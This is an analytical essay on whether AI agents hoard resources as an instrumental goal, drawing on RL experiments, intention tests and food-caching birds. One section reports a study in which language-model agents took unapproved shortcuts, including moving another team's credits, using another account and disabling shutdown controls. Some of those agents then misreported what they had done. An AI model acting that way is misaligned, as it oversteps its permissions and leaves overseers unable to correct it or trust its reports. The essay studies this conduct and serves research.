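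An agent with a satiable goal, such as having five fruits, may still have a reason to acquire more resources, because it may be unsure whether it has reached the goal and could spend them on checking. Suppose it begins with a 1% chance of having miscounted, success is worth 1, and each check halves the remaining chance of failure. The first check adds 0.005 and the second 0.0025. If each check uses resources worth 0.0001, the sixth is still worthwhile, but the seventh isn't, because it adds only about 0.00008. If checks used nothing of value, the agent would always gain from another one, but a very small loss per check is enough to make it stop.

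Other agents can also make acquisition less worthwhile by retaliating. If an agent can take 10 units from a rival, but the rival may respond by destroying 30 of the agent's units, the theft benefits the agent on average only if the chance of retaliation is below one third. Omohundro describes a way to make such a threat credible, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could change its utility function so that it values retribution even when retaliating harms it, then reveal the change to others. A rival that believed this would have less reason to steal.

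Retaliation can also increase hoarding. An agent that expects an attack may need a larger store to survive it, and its rivals may treat that store as a threat. The effect depends on what rivals retaliate against. An agent has reason to gather unclaimed resources if rivals punish theft, but to keep its stock small or hide it if they attack anyone with a large one.

### What an observed hoard would confirm

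Hoarding in one environment cannot confirm that most goals give a reason to acquire resources. The farmers in Fruit Market have only two reward functions, which mirror each other, so their spare fruit shows only that storage can serve that kind of goal under those rules.

The buffer argument also predicts a finite hoard. Keeping a buffer is instrumental convergence in the modest sense, because running out of something an agent needs would hinder it under many different goals. This does not support the claim that agents will acquire resources without limit.

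Even a hoard that keeps growing can have more than one explanation. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4.1 built up a large store of energy, but there was no penalty for keeping it, so the agent had no reason to stop under either argument. Some of Kuriksha's simulated households kept saving because of learning errors, which left them worse off. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but came to treat keys as a goal in themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

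Researchers could test the thesis by training many agents in one world with widely different reward functions, none of which rewards holding resources. A resource is convergent in that world if most of the agents acquire it, and acquire less of it when the researchers remove its uses and retrain them. To find out whether the agents acquire more than a buffer, the researchers could make need and supply predictable, remove rivals and add a small reward penalty for storage. Surpluses kept as buffers should then disappear. If most agents still built up a surplus, and the surplus raised their returns, the need for a buffer could not explain it.

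## Does a hoarding agent reason about its store?

If most agents in such an experiment built up a surplus and earned more reward because of it, that would show that storing fruit is advantageous in their environment. It would not show that any agent reasons instrumentally, which would require the agent to represent its fruit as a means to a later end and to keep it for that reason.

### Four agents with one spare fruit

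An agent in the simplified fruit world has just eaten and has one fruit left. It will be hungry at step 30 and cannot restock until step 40. Four different agents might all keep the fruit until step 30:

- An agent with a reward for holding keeps the fruit for the bonus it earns by carrying it.
- An agent with a learned response gives eating a low probability whenever it is full and its inventory shows one fruit, although nothing in its network represents step 30.
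- A planning agent predicts what will follow from several possible sequences of actions and picks the best one. The store may still be a by-product. If the agent crosses a ripe tree on its way to a trading partner, it picks up fruit automatically, whether or not the plan has any use for it.
- An agent that intends to hold the fruit as a means keeps it in order to have something to eat at step 30. It would eat the fruit now if it could count on another one.

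These explanations can overlap. An agent rewarded for holding fruit might plan how to carry more, and an agent that holds fruit as a means to something else may well have planned to do so. An experiment can distinguish the explanations only where they predict different behaviour.

### When keeping a fruit counts as a means

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define what it means to act for a reason. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

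For the spare fruit, the outcome is having a fruit at step 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the fruit is worth about 7.8 and eating it now is worth 1. If a fruit were certain to be in the inventory at step 30 even after the agent ate this one, eating would be worth 1 + 7.8 = 8.8, which is more than the 7.8 from keeping it. The agent therefore intends to have a fruit at step 30.

The same test excludes side effects, such as the inventory slot that a kept fruit fills. If a pebble filled the slot after the agent ate, eating would still be worth only 1, so the agent does not intend to fill the slot. The result is different for an agent that receives a bonus of 0.1 per step for carrying fruit. Carrying the fruit for 30 steps is worth about 2.6, and a replacement at step 30 would not make up for the lost bonuses, so this agent intends the carrying itself.

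In general, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is another policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes is enough. U is the agent's total utility, which here is its return. The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects out, and it also covers agents with several reasons. Suppose a spare fruit is worth 2 as protection against hunger, 3 for bargaining and 1 if eaten now. Keeping it is worth 5. If the protection were certain anyway, eating would be worth 3, and if the bargaining strength were certain anyway, it would be worth 4. Only when both are certain does eating, now worth 6, become as good as keeping. The agent intends both outcomes, and an experimenter who secured only one of them would see no change.

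The expectations in this formula come from the agent's own model of the world, so an agent cannot intend an outcome it does not believe it can affect. Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. Here the path runs from keeping the fruit to having it at step 30, then to the meal and the reward. Earlier researchers had used the same condition for instrumental goals, but they asked whether an ideal agent would gain by controlling an outcome, which is closer to the question behind the convergence thesis. Intention, by contrast, concerns why a particular agent chose its policy.

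Researchers cannot read a neural network's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places would have looked the same on the original levels, but with the coin directly in front of it, it no longer ran to the end of the level, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

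The behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Few trained agents come close to meeting these conditions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version is very broad. If a change in behaviour is enough to show intent, a thermostat that stops heating when someone lights a fire intends to warm the room. Passing the test shows that an agent's behaviour depends on an outcome, but not that the agent thinks ahead.

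### Why retraining cannot settle the question

The hunger ablation from Fruit Market shows which rewards lead agents to learn to carry fruit, but not how a trained policy chooses its actions. Because the ablation trains a new policy under each reward, a network that can learn only fixed responses to cues would give the same result as one that plans. Each would learn to carry fruit only when trained with the hunger penalty.

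Removing the hunger penalty after a policy has trained would not help much either. Fruit Market players observe their last reward, so they could notice that hunger had become harmless. But trained players are hardly ever hungry, so their observations would be nearly the same with or without the penalty, and all four kinds of agent would keep storing fruit. A useful test has to give the agent information that changes the value of its store.

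### Tests on a frozen policy

A frozen policy is a trained network whose weights no longer change. Its memory layer still works, so it can respond to new information within an episode. Four tests use this ability.

An experimenter can make apples worthless, so that they no longer give a reward or reset hunger. The agent first needs a chance to discover this, for instance by eating a few apples at the start of the episode. If it stored apples as a means to reward or hunger relief, it should then stop storing them. However, an agent that cannot relieve its hunger may empty its inventory because it has learned to eat whenever it is hungry. The experimenter can avoid this by feeding it bananas throughout. If the agent keeps the same stock, it may have a fixed response, or it may have failed to notice the change because apples never lost their value during training.

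The most direct way to apply Ward and colleagues' definition is to signal to the agent that it has a guaranteed supply. For example, a flag could mean that a private tree will be ripe at step 30. Eating the spare fruit at once is then worth more than keeping it, so an agent that was keeping it as a means to have food later should eat it. The agent has to learn what the flag means in episodes where it cannot store anything. Otherwise it could learn to eat spare fruit as a trained response to the flag.

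That precaution has a parallel in research on animal memory. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, argues that a convincing test should ask the animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, researchers taught pigeons to peck a red light if they had just been fed and a green one if they had not. Later, during a different task, the researchers presented both lights without warning, and the pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time. For a hoarding agent, the unexpected question would be the first episode that combines the flag with a chance to store fruit.

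A signal can also give the agent more information than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But naming the explosive may have revealed what the text was about, or led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm.

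The third test introduces a new kind of shortage. If trees were sometimes bare during training, the experimenter could use a gate that shuts the agent away from healthy trees for 60 steps. An agent that stores fruit as a means should pick more before the gate closes. Failure would be less informative than success, since an agent might plan well and still not understand gates. The experimenter would also need an equally unfamiliar gate that cuts off no food, in case the agent stores more whenever it sees something new.

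Finally, the experimenter can offer the agent a better way to avoid hunger, such as a button that resets it. The alternative must earn the agent more reward than keeping its store, which is easy to get wrong. Eating the spare fruit now instead of at step 30 gains the agent only 0.26, because discounting reduces the later reward from 1 to 0.74. If pressing the button at step 30 carries a penalty of 1, the discounted loss is 0.74, so the agent should keep its fruit. It should eat the fruit now and use the button later only if the penalty is below about 0.35.

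| Test | Reward for holding | Learned response | Planning, with the store as a by-product | Holding as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit becomes worthless | Keeps storing | Keeps storing while the usual cues are present | Stock changes only if the route does | Stops storing |
| Supply becomes certain | Keeps storing | No change, unless the signal resembles an old cue | Stock changes only if the route does | Eats the spare fruit |
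| New kind of shortage | No extra storing, since it already holds all it can | No change, unless the shortage resembles an old one | Changes its route, so the stock may rise or fall | Stores more beforehand |
| Cheaper means | Keeps storing | Keeps storing, even if it learns to use the button | Stock changes only if the route does | Lets the store run down |

An agent with a reward for holding can look just like one with a learned response. To tell them apart, the experimenter can inspect the training reward or offer a choice between carrying two fruits and eating one. The experimenter cannot tell from behaviour whether a flexible agent works out each answer by planning, because it may have trained on so many conditions that it has a suitable response ready for nearly all of them.

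### The dispute over food-caching birds

Biologists have faced the same problem with birds that hide (cache) food and recover it later. *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby et al., 2007) reported the best-known experiments. On each of six successive mornings, each jay was in one of two compartments, only one of which ever had breakfast. Food was freely available for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, the jays could cache food in both compartments for the first time, and they put more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment had offered a different food, and the jays preferred to cache each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

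In the same year, Correia and colleagues tested whether jays cache only what they currently want. They let jays eat one food until the birds lost their appetite for it. The jays still preferred to cache that food if it was the one they would lack later. Cheke and Clayton (2011) found in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires* that a related species could prepare for two different future desires even when they conflicted with its present appetite.

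*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) sets out two simpler explanations. One is that when a jay recovers food it wants, it remembers having cached that food there and becomes more likely to do so again. This could account for the results of Correia and of Cheke and Clayton, whose jays had several rounds of caching and recovery. But Raby and colleagues gave their jays only one chance to cache, so those jays had no earlier recovery to learn from.

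The other explanation is that jays tend to even out their supplies by putting each food where they have found less of it. This habit would protect them against a thief that raids a single place, and it requires no thought about tomorrow. It fits both of Raby and colleagues' experiments. Amodio and colleagues point out that the two explanations together cover every published result, although neither does so alone.

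They therefore designed an experiment in which planning and evening out predict opposite choices. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A jay in compartment A on days 1, 4 and 7 might find peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts. If the pattern continued, day 10 would bring macadamia nuts. A jay planning for that day should cache peanuts in A, because there would be none there. A jay evening out past supplies should cache macadamia nuts, which it had found there only once.

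The six jays' behaviour supported neither the planning hypothesis nor the evening-out hypothesis. A statistical comparison gave a probability of 0.997 to a model in which each bird had its own favourite food and no preference between compartments. The best version of the planning hypothesis got 0.0014, and the evening-out hypothesis got 0.00001. A simpler experiment, in which compartments had either food or none, also supported neither. These results do not overturn the scrub-jay findings, since the species was different and the schedule was harder to learn. The evidence is also thin, because one jay in the first experiment cached nothing and another cached a single item.

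Biologists have also run experiments similar to the worthless-resource test. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson) reports that jays search less for food that has lost its value to them. Jays also cache less of a food if they repeatedly find it spoiled or stolen when they return. Because this takes repeated losses, the simpler explanation remains possible, since each disappointing recovery could weaken the habit. Nor is caching always sensible, as Clayton and Dickinson observed in 1999 that scrub-jays without suitable food will cache stones.

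*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* describes an experiment in which eight jays could cache mealworms, which spoil quickly, in trays that they would get back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. The researchers expected the delay to affect their caching, but found no sign that it did. The jays may not have planned to recover the food, or may not have learned which tray went with which delay.

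Some biologists had taken re-caching, in which jays move their food after another bird has watched them hide it, as evidence that jays consider what a thief knows. In 2012, van der Vaart and colleagues published a computer model in which a simulated jay without this knowledge produces a similar pattern because stress makes it cache more. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* reports two experiments with eight real jays and rejects this explanation. The model showed that a simple rule could produce the behaviour, but an experiment was needed to test whether jays follow that rule.

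Vinken (2024), in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae*, simulated small birds of the tit family in winter. The simulated birds decided whether to eat or hoard based on their stomach contents, their fat reserves or both. Simple rules reproduced the daily pattern of hoarding and retrieval in real birds if the simulated birds hoarded only surplus food and responded to their fat reserves. Vinken also found that day length predicted the body mass of British tits, which reflects their fat reserves, better than recent temperature did.

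A bird may learn something from every trial, and experimenters cannot prevent this. Raby and colleagues avoided the problem by using a single caching session. An experimenter working with an artificial agent can repeat the critical trial thousands of times from exactly the same starting point, and can also examine the network's internals.

### Planning inside trained networks

A model-free agent has no explicit model of the world, but it may still learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what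 it does.

Bush and colleagues began with probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether and where it would push a box from that square. Both did much better than probes given only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched its eventual moves more closely.

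A probe can detect information that the agent never uses, so they also changed the network's activity directly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They altered the activity so that it represented never stepping on the short route and taking a first step onto the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent solved 90 to 99% of the levels by the long route. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28 to 34%. In another 200 levels, where they altered the planned route of a box, the success rates were 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32% for random changes.

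This is good evidence that reward alone can train a network to plan, but not evidence about storage, because Sokoban has nothing to store. The network's internal layout also matches the puzzle's grid, which makes routes easy to represent and find. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Fruit Market is harder than Sokoban because players see only part of the map and the other players also move, harvest and trade.

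The method would also work for a store of fruit. A researcher could train one probe to predict when the agent will eat the fruit it is holding, and another to predict when it expects to find a ripe tree. The researcher would then alter the network's activity so that it represented finding a ripe tree at step 30. If the agent ate its spare fruit at once, and altering unrelated activity had no such effect, this would show that its decision to store fruit depends on a prediction about supply.

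*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with more to gain from a reserve. The agent, which is model-free and has a memory layer, looks for food and water on a 96-by-96 grid called ForageWorld while avoiding predators. It sees only a 9-by-11 patch at a time. Food runs out locally, so the agent has to leave and come back. After exploring a new map, trained agents returned directly to places where they had found food. They favoured places they had visited recently and avoided those where they had met more predators.

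Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the network's activity to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with better-than-chance accuracy. They interpret this as a sign of planning, but it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions, because an agent that habitually returns to the same places is predictable even if it never compares alternatives. The network had also been trained to report the agent's position. Without that extra training, the predictions were no better than chance, so the foraging reward alone was not enough to produce this information.

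The experiment also does not show that the agent plans for a surplus. The agent earned 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy levels were all above half, and 0.3 when one of them was below. The designers chose this reward to encourage a buffer in those levels. An agent that keeps its food level above half is therefore doing what it is directly rewarded for, regardless of what its network predicts.

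### Shortcuts that language models take when they help

Language models suit frozen-policy tests because an experimenter can change the situation without retraining them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that broke a rule. In one, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget. The model could cut back the service and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts included submitting a job under another account and disabling the controls that would shut a process down.

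Each of the seven tasks had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The models used the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. This average describes few of the models well, because two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. Three of the tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, shortcut use rose by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 attempts. Telling the models that the task was critical had no comparable effect. The researchers also compared two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Shortcut use was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut did nothing for the task than when it was useful. This comes close to the worthless-resource test and suggests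 that some of the behaviour depended on what the shortcut would achieve.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran something like the cheaper-means test on the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most cases. With the official procedure blocked, the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. When reporting the blockage also counted as completing the task, they used the shortcut in only 4 of 18. A simple reminder to report problems and not break the rules also reduced the figure to 4 of 18, so the reporting option may have worked mainly by reminding the models of the rule rather than by giving them a better means.

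None of this shows hoarding. In one budget task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from the other team without permission, which left it with no surplus. A test for hoarding could let models choose how much to transfer, vary how uncertain the next bill is, and measure how much they take beyond the shortfall.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

Unlike jays and Fruit Market players, language-model agents can also write down why they act, but the same study gives reasons for caution about what they write. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had avoided bypassing the platform's controls, although it had modified the controls that would have shut down its process. Kimi K2.6 edited a file that governed the process it was supervising, then reported that it had not modified the cost controls. The researchers could check both claims against the state of the computer. They cannot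 check a claim about reasons this way, so it deserves less trust.

Written reasoning can mislead without containing anything false, by leaving out what influenced a choice or by giving a plausible justification for a choice that had other causes. Some developers also encrypt their models' reasoning and release only summaries. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore scored what the models did to the computer, and treat reasoning traces as evidence that other findings can overturn.

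Explanations are still useful as hypotheses to test. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. GPT-4's explanation helped the researchers see what to look for, but the change in behaviour is better evidence that "monkey" was a means to "banana". Similarly, an agent that writes that it is saving energy for a shortage should save less when told that no shortage can occur.

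### Which tests researchers have run on hoarding agents

For the clearest cases of surplus, the published comparisons do not include the decisive tests.

| Case | Closest evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Spare fruit in Fruit Market | Agents retrained without the hunger penalty carry almost none | Any of the four tests on a frozen policy |
| Hiders that lock ramps | They began after seekers had learned to use ramps | Ramps that seekers visibly cannot reach |
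| Over-saving households in Kuriksha's economy | Savings far above the best level bring no reward | A familiar household with a newly guaranteed income |
| GPT-4.1's energy store in the Sugarscape-style study | More energy when the prompt listed coordinates | A prompt that makes extra energy useless or supply certain |
| Small language models that overshoot targets | They kept consuming despite a penalty for excess | The same task with a store they can keep and use later |

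A trained apple farmer carries most of its apples in order to sell them, so making apples inedible would hardly affect their value to it. A better test would surround the farmer with players that visibly refuse every offer, while giving it enough bananas to stay fed. If it kept gathering as many apples as before, the most likely explanation would be a learned response. If its stock fell within the episode, the experimenter would still have to check whether it had met similar refusals in training and learned to carry less after them.

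In the hide-and-seek case, hiders lock the ramps while the seekers are still unable to move, so they cannot yet see whether these seekers can climb. Replacing the seekers with ones that never learned to use ramps would therefore not change what the hiders observe when they decide. The experimenter could instead place the ramps in an area that hiders can enter and seekers plainly cannot. If the hiders still lock the ramps, they are not responding to what the seekers could do with them.

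GPT-4.1's store would be the easiest to test, because a sentence in the prompt can set up each condition. One version could state that energy above 200 units has no effect, and another that every agent receives enough energy to survive at each step. A third could state that all sources will disappear for 300 steps, during which an agent that keeps moving would need 600 units. A fourth could add a resting action that uses no energy. Each sentence might also hint at what the experimenter expects, so the experiment would need control prompts that mention energy equally often without changing its value.
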